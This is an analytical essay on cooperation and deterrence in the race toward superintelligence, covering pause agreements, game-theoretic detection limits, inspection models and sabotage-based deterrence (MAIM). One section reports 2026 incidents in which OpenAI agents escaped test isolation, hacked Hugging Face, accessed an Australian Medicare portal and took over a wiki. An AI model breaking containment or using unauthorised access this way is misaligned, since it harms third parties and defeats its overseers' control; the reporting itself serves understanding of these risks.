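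OpenAI responded within hours. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence and raising the limits as safety methods improve. These limits resemble the moving safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but permission to go further would depend on the safeguards a developer could demonstrate. OpenAI wants the same standards to apply to every company, so that careful ones do not lose out to faster ones. UA.News notes that OpenAI did not say what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

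Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). These releases show that competition continued through the autumn, but all four came before Anthropic's essay, so they are not evidence of how Google responded to it.

American law makes it risky for companies to agree on a date to stop. UA.News reports that a joint slowdown by competitors could count as a cartel, and that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether it would be legal. A limit set by law would avoid this problem and also bind a company that its rivals did not trust. Amodei argues that only legislation can ensure that everyone complies. But American legislation would not bind developers in China.

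Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. He proposes that the United States pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Pausing first requires some confidence that China would follow.

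Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's strategy of staying at the frontier to set an example. He argues that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence by racing itself, and that it could set the same example from second place. If he is right, a six-week delay may reassure rivals less than the company's continued effort to stay in front alarms them.

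Amodei has said Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety and security work by January. A long extension while competitors released stronger models would be more convincing than the original six weeks, because it would risk much more of the company's lead.

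## What does extreme speed do to cooperation?

No court can make rival laboratories or states keep a promise to hold back. They may keep it anyway if they expect to go on dealing with each other, because a side that cheats gains at first but loses later, when its rival responds. An abrupt transition could end before the rival responds, which would weaken this reason to cooperate.

### How the future sustains restraint

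Suppose two laboratories choose every month whether to hold back or race, and each learns at the end of the month what the other did. A laboratory's payoff for that month is T if it cheats by racing alone, R if both hold back, and P if both race. T is larger than R, which is larger than P, and a laboratory that holds back alone gets less than P. If they played for only one month, this would be a prisoner's dilemma and both would race.

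Now suppose both use a grim trigger, so a single breach leads to permanent racing. Let δ be the weight a laboratory gives to next month compared with this one. If it is perfectly patient, δ is the chance that there will be a next month. Keeping the agreement is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

Cheating brings T once and P in every later month, which is worth

T + δP / (1 − δ)

Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

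δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, keeping the agreement is worth at least as much as cheating only if the weight on future payoffs is at least 2/4, or one half. At a weight of 0.6, keeping the agreement is worth 7.5 and cheating 6.5. At 0.4, keeping it is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7. A high weight makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two laboratories that each expect the other to race every month will still race.

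Real rivals do not move in monthly rounds, so the important quantity is how long a cheat can race before the other side responds. Call this time L, and suppose the interaction ends at random at rate h, for example because someone reaches superintelligence. If there is no other reason to discount the future, e^(−hL), the chance that the interaction is still going after L, takes the place of δ. With the same payoffs, it must be at least one half, so

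L ≤ ln 2 / h ≈ 0.69 / h

If the average time to the end is a year, detection and response together can take up to about 8 months. If it is a month, they can take about 21 days, and if it is a week, about 5 days. The arithmetic is the same if only how the race ends matters. In that case, T is the value to a side if the end comes while it alone is racing, R is the value if the end comes while both sides are holding back, and P is the value if it comes while both are racing.

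A larger payoff for cheating shortens these limits. If T is 21, the weight must be at least 0.9, and the limits fall from 8 months to 38 days and from 21 days to about 3 days.

Speed affects restraint in this calculation only by changing how long a response takes compared with how long a cheat needs for a decisive gain. If development and response both became ten times faster, hL would stay the same and so would the best choice. An abrupt transition is dangerous if AI does a year's research in a month while governments still need weeks to interpret intelligence, consult allies and agree on a response. The cheat may also have slow steps, such as building chip factories, which give its rival more time.

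### An experiment with fast responses

*A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012) tested how the speed of response affects cooperation. Students played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds at a time, with a new partner each time. Over a full minute, mutual cooperation earned each player 10 points, defecting alone earned 14 or 18, mutual defection earned 4 or 8, and cooperating alone earned nothing. Each point was worth 5 cents.

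In one version, players could switch at any moment and their partner saw the change at once. In another, the minute had eight equal steps, and players learned only at the end of each step what their partner had done. In the third, they learned this only when the minute ended. The table gives the median share of time that pairs spent in mutual cooperation after 12 minutes of practice.

| Payoffs for defecting alone and for mutual defection | Switch at any moment | Eight steps | One choice |
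|---|---|---|---|
| 14 and 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 and 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 and 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 and 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 89% | 25% | 0% |

Friedman and Oprea then varied the number of steps from 2 to 60. Cooperation stayed low with 2 or 4 steps. It rose almost linearly as the steps became shorter, and with one-second steps it was close to the level in the continuous game.

Standard theory predicts no cooperation in any version, because both players know when the minute ends and each would try to defect just before the other, as in a preemption game. Friedman and Oprea explain the cooperation by assuming that players don't mind losing a little. If τ is the reaction time as a share of the minute, a player who cooperates until the partner defects loses at most (T + P − R)τ compared with perfect timing. With T = 18, P = 4 and R = 10, that is 12τ. Players took about 0.6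 seconds to answer a defection, or 1% of the minute, so they risked about 0.12 points. When the minute was divided into eight steps, they risked 1.5 points.

From this assumption and some simplifications, they predict that pairs will cooperate for a share of the minute equal to

1 − √2 × T / (R − P) × τ

For the same payoffs the formula gives 96% in the continuous game and 47% with eight steps, against the observed 89% and 50%.

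Fast responses also helped players recover from mistakes and provocations. When someone defected before the last ten seconds of the continuous game, the defector switched back first in 82% of cases, and 85% of pairs eventually resumed cooperating. But cooperation collapsed in the final seconds. Laboratories that could both see the end of the race approaching might behave the same way.

Every game lasted 60 seconds, however quickly players could respond, so the experiment shows that quicker responses help cooperation but does not test what happens when everything speeds up together. Defecting could earn a player a few cents but never win the game outright. Players also saw each other's choices perfectly, which rivals in an AI race cannot do.

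### An agreement that expires as computing power grows

A pause agreement can become harder to keep even if neither side breaks it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. At full speed, the leader would take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower advances through its own research and through ideas that spread from the leader (diffusion).

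If the leader halts, diffusion slows as the gap closes, because the follower has less left to copy. The follower therefore needs longer than its six-month lag to catch up. Let u be the ratio of its progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research at the moment of the halt. If its own research proceeds at a constant speed,

catch-up time / lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

When u is about 3.9, the ratio is 2, so a six-month lag corresponds to a catch-up time of 12 months. Gan's full model, in which research accelerates, is set to match the same 12 months, and diffusion provides 81% of the follower's initial progress.

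Now both countries agree to stop capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research. The capability gap between them stays fixed, but both keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. Because of diminishing returns, their research capacity doubles only once a year. A secret programme that starts later in the pause has more computing power, so it catches up faster. It would need 12 months to catch up if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started a year later and 5.7 months if it started after two years. The leader has to discover the programme and restart its own research within that time.

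Gan gives each country a value of 1 for surviving. Controlling the outcome is worth another 4, which the countries split equally unless one breaks out alone. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both hold back, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. After subtracting development costs, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret breakout 3.2 and a race 1. A country that waits while its rival breaks out gets 0.6. In the letters used above, T is 3.2, R is 2.5 and P is 1.

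Inspectors discover cheating at random, at a rate of m per month. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it escapes detection but 1 if it is caught in time, because its rival then restarts and the two race. A country gains nothing by cheating if the chance of being caught in time is at least (T − R) / (T − P), the same fraction as in the repeated game. Here it is 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

This requirement is modest. At the start of the pause, inspectors who would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme are good enough, because they have a 32% chance of finding it within the first 12 months. Inspections must be more intensive when the catch-up time is shorter.

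They also cost money. In Gan's example each country pays 27 × m, and it will not pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. That limits m to about 0.056 a month, which deters cheating only while catching up takes at least 6.9 months. The catch-up time falls below that at month 18.9. After that date a higher m could still deter cheating, but the agreement would cost each country more than it gains. The next table shows how the date changes with the assumptions.

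| Assumption changed | Last month in which restraint is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower verifiably matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has the leader's computing power and copies nothing | Never |
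| The countries are equal, and 12 months' worth of full-speed progress is decisive | 12.4 |
| The full-speed transition takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |

Unlike the other dates, 31.8 marks the point when too little of the pause remains for a cheating country to catch up before the planned restart. Matching safety research makes the agreement worth more to both countries, so they will pay more for inspections and have less reason to cheat.

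The last row supports the argument that speed itself is not decisive. Doubling the length of the transition hardly changes the date, because Gan keeps the follower's initial catch-up time at 12 months. Faster growth in computing power brings the date forward by eight months because it shortens the time left to respond. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would have a catch-up time of 4.4 months from the start, so inspections could never sustain a pause at the original price, but could at half that price.

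Gan compares these results with Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause from 2035 to 2040. That is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in the main example. A fixed rule for inspectors would also become outdated, because finding a secret programme within ten months would be soon enough at the start of a pause but too late a year into it.

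If governments believed the high risks in the scenario the model draws on, punishing a cheater by restarting the race could become too dangerous. In that scenario, an immediate race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, compared with 2.3% for a 36-month pause that both countries respect. A leader that discovered cheating early on would rather keep waiting than join such a race, so the follower could cheat without fear of punishment. The threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement is then sustainable until month 10.4. The 2.3% also assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. If the follower's programme ran to completion regardless, even a 24-month pause would leave a 79% risk.

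The dates are illustrative, since no evidence establishes what governments would give up or how they value control. The model also treats being overtaken as a strategic defeat, even though in its main calibration a paused leader that is overtaken restarts at month 36 and still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6. The agreement therefore expires on schedule only if a country could use a temporary lead to do lasting damage.

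At the minimum level of inspection needed for deterrence, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. To catch 90% of breakouts at the start of the pause, each country would have to spend about 5.2 units on inspection in the model, more than three times its gain from the agreement. Limiting chips as well as research may be cheaper. The follower's catch-up time shrinks only because its computing power grows, so in the model a verified freeze on computing power would keep that time constant.

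### How long detection took in 2026

Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, give some idea of how long detection and disclosure can take. In June 2026, an agent gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, agents that were supposed to be isolated during security tests broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

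| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Access began | 11 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI learned of it | 20 July (9 days) | Mid-August (about 8 weeks) |
| OpenAI told the victim | About 20 July (9 days) | 10 September (84 days) |
| The public learned of OpenAI's role | 21 July (10 days) | 23 September (97 days) |

The Hugging Face dates come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The attack by OpenAI's agents ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI had a security alert on 19 July and connected it to the attack the next day, a week after the attack ended. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai report in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* that the FBI also knew of the attack before OpenAI noticed.

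In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had already seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that in September an independent researcher found evidence that agents had used two hijacked accounts to probe Hugging Face as early as 13 May. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the May event, though researchers thought the probing went further than OpenAI's report described.

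OpenAI found the Medicare access while reviewing old activity after the July attack, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post drawing on the company's statement and press reports. OpenAI took nearly four weeks to tell Australia because it wanted to finish investigating first, and later said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* adds that the warning went to a public mailbox and took five more days to reach the government's cyber security centre. The government's own systems had missed the intrusion, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an official investigation would examine why.

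Outsiders sometimes had to force disclosure. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a German wiki site only after Reuters reported it (Nolan, 2026). The company said the industry had no established standard for disclosing such behaviour, according to PYMNTS.

None of these lags measures how long a state would need to discover a rival's secret AI programme. A foreign government could not search the rival's records as OpenAI could search its own, so secret progress might take much longer to find. But a large training programme uses many chips and a lot of electricity for months, while the Hugging Face attack lasted three days. Intelligence agencies would also be looking for a rival's programme, whereas OpenAI did not know it had anything to look for.

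The incidents do show that a warning sign is of little use until it reaches someone who understands it and can act. They also show how long it can take to warn others after a discovery. In Gan's example, a one-month delay between finding a secret programme and restarting research ends the agreement four months earlier, and OpenAI took almost that long to warn Australia after discovering the access. By the simple rule above, a nine-day response would be fast enough for a race likely to end within about a month. An 84-day response would be too slow for that race, but fast enough for one likely to last a year.

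### Letting machines respond

Software can react much faster than governments. Friedman and Oprea cite ATPCO, a computerised system from the early 1990s that let airlines adjust their fares rapidly and monitor their rivals' fares. According to the US Department of Justice, the system made it easier for airlines to keep prices high, costing consumers up to $2 billion. The case illustrates how rivals' quick responses can discourage a firm from abandoning cooperation.

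Software that responds within a second leaves no time to discover that a sensor has failed or that a rival's new data centre has an innocent purpose, as people can when they take a day to decide. The resulting mistakes may be harder to reverse in an AI race than in ordinary business. An airline that matches a price cut by mistake can raise its fares again, but an automatic response in an AI race might restart a dangerous training run or launch a cyberattack on a data centre.

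Checking more often also produces more false alarms unless each check becomes more accurate. Suppose a monitoring system raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks, and its errors are independent. It would raise one about every 14 months if it checked every hour, and about every three hours if it checked every second.

Two automated systems could turn one error into a real race. If A's software wrongly detects that B is racing and restarts A's research, B's software will detect a real breach and restart B's research. A's software will then correctly detect that B is racing. Under a grim trigger, neither side would ever stop. Gan's model excludes this danger because inspectors' findings in it are never false.

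Temporary punishment makes errors less harmful and can still deter cheating. Suppose each side's payoff is 5 when it cheats alone, 3 under mutual restraint and 1 under mutual racing. If the interaction ends on average after a month and a response takes 10 days, about 15 days of mutual racing, followed by a return to restraint, would make cheating unprofitable. A false alarm would then interrupt restraint for about two weeks instead of ending it permanently, though even two weeks of racing could be disastrous if the technology were dangerous enough.

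The same example leaves time for human judgement. A permanent punishment can deter cheating if it begins within 21 days, so if detection takes 10 days, officials have up to 11 to check the evidence and decide. They could use that time better if they had already agreed how to respond. The shared warning signs that Wagman proposes could include a rapid rise in the share of AI research done by AI alone or an unusual increase in computing power. Each sign would be tied in advance to development steps that must slow or stop, so officials would only have to establish whether it had appeared, without negotiating a response during a crisis.

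Software could take the steps that are easy to reverse, such as alerting both governments or suspending a training run, and leave restarts and attacks to people. Suspending your own training doesn't punish a cheat, but it does little harm if the alarm is false. This division works while a decisive gain takes weeks. If it took only hours, officials would have to let software punish a suspected breach or risk responding too late.

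## Would threats of attack or sabotage steady the race or start a war?

Restarting the race is a mild response to a rival that breaks away. A state could also attack the rival's data centres, or threaten to, in the hope that the rival will hold back. The reasons states go to war over an expected shift in power bear on whether such threats would help.

### Why a declining state might attack

War is destructive, so two states that could foresee its result should both prefer a settlement that reflects the result and spares them the damage. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), James Fearon asked why rational states sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is that each side knows its own strength better than its rival does and has a reason to exaggerate it. Another is a commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger will later have the power and the motive to break any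 deal it makes today. Robert Powell argued in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power can cause war in this way even if neither side has any secrets. The weakening state makes a preventive attack because it expects to be weaker later.

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period, and the declining state values each period at 0.9 times the one before. Holding the whole prize permanently is worth 10 to that state. If it fights now, it has an even chance of winning the whole prize permanently, but war damage reduces its payoff by 0.1 in every period whether it wins or loses, so fighting is worth (0.5 − 0.1) × 10 = 4.

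The rising state can try to keep the peace by offering the whole of this period's prize, which is worth 1. But it can't credibly promise that from the next period on it will offer more than the declining state could get by fighting at that point. If the declining state's chance of winning will have fallen to 0.1 by next period, fighting then will be worth nothing. The best peace available today is therefore worth only 1, which is less than fighting now, so the declining state attacks. If its chance will fall only to 0.45, fighting next period will be worth 3.5, or 3.15 today. Adding this period's prize makes the best peace worth 4.15, which is more than fighting now, so the state does not attack. It attacks if its chance will fall below about 0.43.

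Whether the shift leads to war therefore depends on its speed. If the declining state's chance of winning fell from 0.5 to 0.1 in eight steps of 0.05, the rising state could offer enough concessions to keep the peace at every step, although the declining state would end up just as weak as after a sudden drop. An abrupt transition is dangerous because most of the shift could happen before concessions can make up for it.

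| Case | Value of fighting now | Value of the best peace |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning drops to 0.1 | 4 | 1 |
| Chance of winning drops to 0.45 | 4 | 4.15 |
| Drops to 0.45, and the state values the next period at 0.99 | 40 | 35.65 |
| Drops to 0.1, and war costs 0.6 per period | −1 | 1 |

Patience makes the state more aggressive here, although it helps sustain restraint in a repeated game. A state that values the next period 99% as much as the current one attacks over a drop of only five percentage points, because it cares more about the long future in which it will be weak.

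In the model, a state never attacks if it would lose more from war than it could win, which may well be true of nuclear war. If war reduces its payoff by 0.6 per period, fighting is worth −1 and letting its rival take everything is worth 0, so it doesn't fight. But a government that considered domination as bad as nuclear destruction might still attack. Sabotaging a rival would also harm a state far less than fighting a nuclear war, so a government that would never invade its rival might still try to wreck the rival's computers.

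### Do leaders expect such a shift?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, applies a general framework for preventive war to the development of AGI. Burdette and Demelash are among the researchers most sceptical that such a war is likely. Much depends on what leaders believe. According to the newsletter Import AI, the research implies that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. The newsletter describes a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because a well-informed government might be more willing to attack.

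So far, leaders do not seem to expect a sudden shift. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as they have no concrete evidence of it. According to IAPS, influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* finds that American officials assume they can stay ahead, while Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

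Disbelief in superintelligence mostly delays the danger of an attack. In the model, a state attacks because it expects its power to drop. A government that had ignored superintelligence for years might change its mind within weeks if a rival's AI visibly began to improve itself, and it would then expect the whole drop at once. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely in these circumstances.

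Their other reasons for doubt are that cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a rival's programme and that the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine either going to war over something that looks harmless. Yet the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis, and leaders might do so again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China.

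Secrecy, Fearon's other explanation for war, could apply too. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two sides could go to war because each expects to win. For example, one side might not know that its rival had already hacked its forces.

In the collection from Perry World House and RAND, Sarah Kreps takes the unusual view that speeding up AGI development could make the strategic balance more stable by bringing clarity sooner. This could be true if uncertainty is the main cause of war, but if the main cause is the commitment problem, faster development makes war more likely because more of the shift in power happens in each period.

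### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the temptation to attack could keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole control of AI before it succeeds. A state that expects this has little reason to make the bid.

The rivals would respond in steps, known as an escalation ladder. They would begin with espionage to find out what the project is doing and where it is vulnerable. They could then secretly interfere with training runs, launch open cyberattacks, and physically strike data centres. At the extreme, they would threaten targets unrelated to AI. Starting low on the ladder gives the other side a chance to back down.

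Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* sets out the preferences this argument requires, assuming the United States leads. China must prefer the risk of war to American domination, or it would not carry out its threat. The United States must prefer giving up some AI development to fighting, or it would ignore the threat. If both conditions hold, neither country races or attacks.

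Hendrycks and colleagues expect this balance to remain stable only if states maintain it. States would have to explain their escalation ladders to each other and discuss which projects they consider intolerable. They would need good enough intelligence to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs consumer chatbots, and effective cyberweapons to disable the dangerous one. They should build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few civilians, and should not fortify them heavily, because rivals could see that as preparation for a bid for dominance. Over time, inspections would replace much of the spying.

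The name resembles mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, and judge that MAIM lacks four and that the other three are uncertain. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that this is the wrong test, because nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM stops a project before it can do harm. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and say it only has to hold for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify.

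MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis, applies a more general test. Deterrence needs a red line that a state would have to cross to reach its goal. Others must be able to explain the line clearly, see when the state crosses it, and have the means and the will to act. The harm they threaten must exceed what the state hopes to gain, and the state must weigh the two when deciding what to do. Abecassis thinks MAIM fails several of these conditions.

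### Where is the red line?

AI progress is gradual, unlike a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing" problem, because a state can advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Abecassis likewise thinks it would be hard to justify an attack at any particular point, because he expects the speed-up researchers get from AI to grow smoothly.

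Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does have a red line, an "intelligence recursion", which a state crosses when a huge number of its AIs carry out AI research with no human involvement. They add that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have said they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid.

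The comparison with the power grid helps them only in part. The victim of a blackout notices it at once, so the only doubt is whether it is bad enough to justify a response. A rival may also be unsure whether a laboratory has automated its research, because the laboratory could keep a few people to approve decisions that its AIs had in effect already made.

The red line may also come too late. Abecassis thinks the step from permitted software development to a decisive weapon could be very short once AI can do research alone. He would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Factories and data centres are easier to watch than research methods, but a limit on them would delay many benefits of AI as well as the dangers. A related difficulty is that a model trained to be better at programming will probably also be better at AI research.

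Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals plenty of time to intervene. If it turned out to be faster, they say, states could use inspections to enforce an earlier line. This is a reasonable answer for a transition that takes many months, but if it took weeks, the earlier line would have to be in place beforehand, so MAIM would need inspections from the start.

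### Would rivals see it in time?

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states could watch each other well enough for deterrence to work. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms and more efficient use of data. Senior American officials said they were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than leading American models. Spies would also have to follow many laboratories at once, and each government would have a reason to spread false information that made its own programme look less advanced. What a government's spies learned about a rival's progress could also help it catch up.

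A government that failed to notice a rival's breakthrough could end up dominated, while one that mistook an ordinary cloud-computing project for a bid for superintelligence could start a war.

False alarms could outnumber correct ones. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival has secretly begun a recursion, and an intelligence agency detects 90% of real cases but also raises the alarm in 10% of innocent ones. About two-thirds of its alarms would be false, because innocent cases are far more common. If it raised the alarm in only 1% of innocent cases, about 17% of its alarms would still be false.

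Arnold also describes a spiral of fear, in which a state close to superintelligence may expect its rival to attack and therefore attack first. This is a preemption game in which the players race to strike instead of to deploy.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information could cause a war, but say the race to superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM. States would indeed fear each other's projects anyway, but a doctrine can change how they respond to a mistake. A government with no plan to attack might respond to a false alarm by spying harder or speeding up its own research. If it had spent years preparing and threatening sabotage, its officials would be under more pressure to carry it out.

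The proposed remedy is more openness, which states could demand under threat of sabotage. Abecassis thinks this argument is circular, because rivals need inspections to know when to carry out the threat but must first make a credible threat to get the inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states would prefer seeing into each other's projects to an all-out race, and that the danger of attack would push reluctant states towards inspections.

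Even an imperfect threat might persuade states to accept inspections. A state with nothing to hide could open its data centres to inspectors to avoid a mistaken attack, and rivals would then become more suspicious of any state that refused. But inspectors would also learn where the data centres are most vulnerable, so a state would let them in only if it thought inspections made an attack much less likely.

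The two sides would not be able to monitor each other's projects equally well. IAPS expects China to track American projects closely because American security is too weak to prevent it. Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate, although Chinese companies publish many of their models. If he is right, Washington would be more likely to decide whether to attack based on poor information, even if Beijing understood the American programme well.

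### Can sabotage stop a project?

A state can deter a rival's project by denial, which means convincing the rival that the project will fail, or by punishment, which means convincing it that the harm from retaliation will outweigh the gains even if the project succeeds. MAIM relies mainly on denial, so its success depends largely on how well sabotage works.

Suppose a state's project costs 10 and success would be worth 100. If sabotage stops the project with probability s, starting it is worth 100 × (1 − s) − 10 on average. The threat of sabotage alone deters the state only if sabotage works more than 90% of the time. If it works half the time, the project is still worth 40 on average, so rivals have to threaten punishment too. They could probably punish the state only if its project failed, since success would make it dominant and put it out of reach. Because the project fails half the time,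 the punishment would have to do more than 80 in damage to deter the state.

In his MIRI essay, Abecassis doubts that sabotage could come close to 90%. Developers watch training closely and can restore the last good version of a model if someone tampers with it. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have hit. An attack on computers spread across many sites would face similar limits, because operators could notice it and switch off the power. In the few war games Abecassis has seen, sabotage slowed AI development on both sides but never stopped it. He concludes that MAIM would have to rely on punishment, which is more likely to escalate.

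Mazarr thinks neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He and two RAND colleagues argued in an earlier essay that a threat to destroy a programme may not persuade a state to halt it, because the state would lose the programme either way.

Hendrycks and Khoja are more confident. The most advanced AI needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. The supply chains for the best chips are fragile, and powerful states could block them for months or years. Protecting everything would take money and time away from research, so even a state determined to race would progress more slowly. Its efforts to fortify itself would also reveal its intentions.

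On the evidence so far, sabotage would probably delay a project rather than end it, but the delay could still prevent a war. In the preventive-war example, the state attacks if its chance of winning drops from 0.5 to 0.1 in one period, but not if the same decline takes eight periods. Repeated sabotage that slowed the leader could keep the decline gradual enough for peace, even if it never deterred the leader from trying. The war games are consistent with this, since Abecassis describes the continual sabotage in them as a stable pattern.

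A reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article argues that stealing a rival's model is a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two sides. Theft is less likely than a missile strike to start a war, but it gives another developer a dangerous model.

### How far would it escalate?

A state that sabotages its rival risks retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear policy, which said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A missile strike on a data centre would be even more provocative. China's leaders might decide that they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war, in which case their threat of sabotage or attack would not be credible.

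Suppose a government considers domination a loss of 100 and nuclear war a loss of 1,000. It sees a 40% chance that its rival's project will bring domination, and sabotage would halve that chance. Sabotage would reduce its expected loss from domination by 20, so it should go ahead only if the risk of starting a nuclear war is below 2%. If it were certain that the project would bring domination without sabotage, the limit would rise to 5%. Doubts about superintelligence and about sabotage therefore both weaken the threat. A failed attempt could be the worst result, because it would provoke the rival without slowing it down.

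Other governments would also have to accept sabotage as legitimate. Wildeford and Delaney note that people currently see training an AI model as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials come to understand the danger. They regard sabotage as self-defence against an aggressive bid for dominance. The sabotaged country would be unlikely to agree, and its view would determine whether it retaliated.

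Their main reply is that the escalation ladder makes conflict more orderly, because a state can show its displeasure with a small act of sabotage and leave time for talks. Without the ladder, frightened states might go straight to a large attack. A weaker state like Russia might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leading models.

This requires the rival to understand the message. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on anyone knowing who carried out an attack, since the risk of sabotage is itself a deterrent. That is true of denial, but a laboratory whose training run fails for no obvious reason may blame its own engineers. Even if it suspects sabotage, it won't know whose red line it has crossed or how to prevent another attack. The lower steps of the ladder can work as warnings only if the attacker reveals itself, which makes retaliation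 more likely.

Escalating step by step also takes time. If a government needs two weeks after each step to see whether its rival has backed down, five steps take ten weeks. That would be fast enough if a recursion took a year. If it took a month, the government would have to skip the early steps, and the rival could foresee that the first attack might be large. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues had a related fear of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would be watching intently for a critical moment that neither could identify with confidence.

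### Why both sides might sabotage each other anyway

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that states will threaten sabotage but rarely have to use it. Root (2026) finds a less reassuring equilibrium in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper. His first model is a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China each decide once whether to cooperate or sabotage the other. Mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but in equilibrium both countries choose sabotage.

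He then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the possibility of a preemptive strike. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and reduces stability. Only the cumulative dangers that both countries share, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI, have the opposite effect, and they could create conditions for cooperation against proliferation.

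The table uses invented payoffs to show how the additions could have these effects. Its last column gives the weight a state must place on the next round for a grim trigger to sustain cooperation.

| Game | Sabotage alone | Both cooperate | Both sabotage | Cooperate while the other sabotages | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Wonder weapon added | 9 | 3 | 2 | −4 | 86% |
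| Disarming strike added | 9 | 3 | 2 | −4 | No weight is enough |
| Shared danger added | 2.5 | 3 | −4.5 | −10.5 | None |

In the basic game, a state gains 1 by sabotaging a cooperative rival and loses 1 by trusting a rival that sabotages it. The wonder weapon adds 5 to both the gain and the loss when a state gets ahead through sabotage, raising each to 6. States therefore have a stronger incentive to sabotage, out of both greed and fear.

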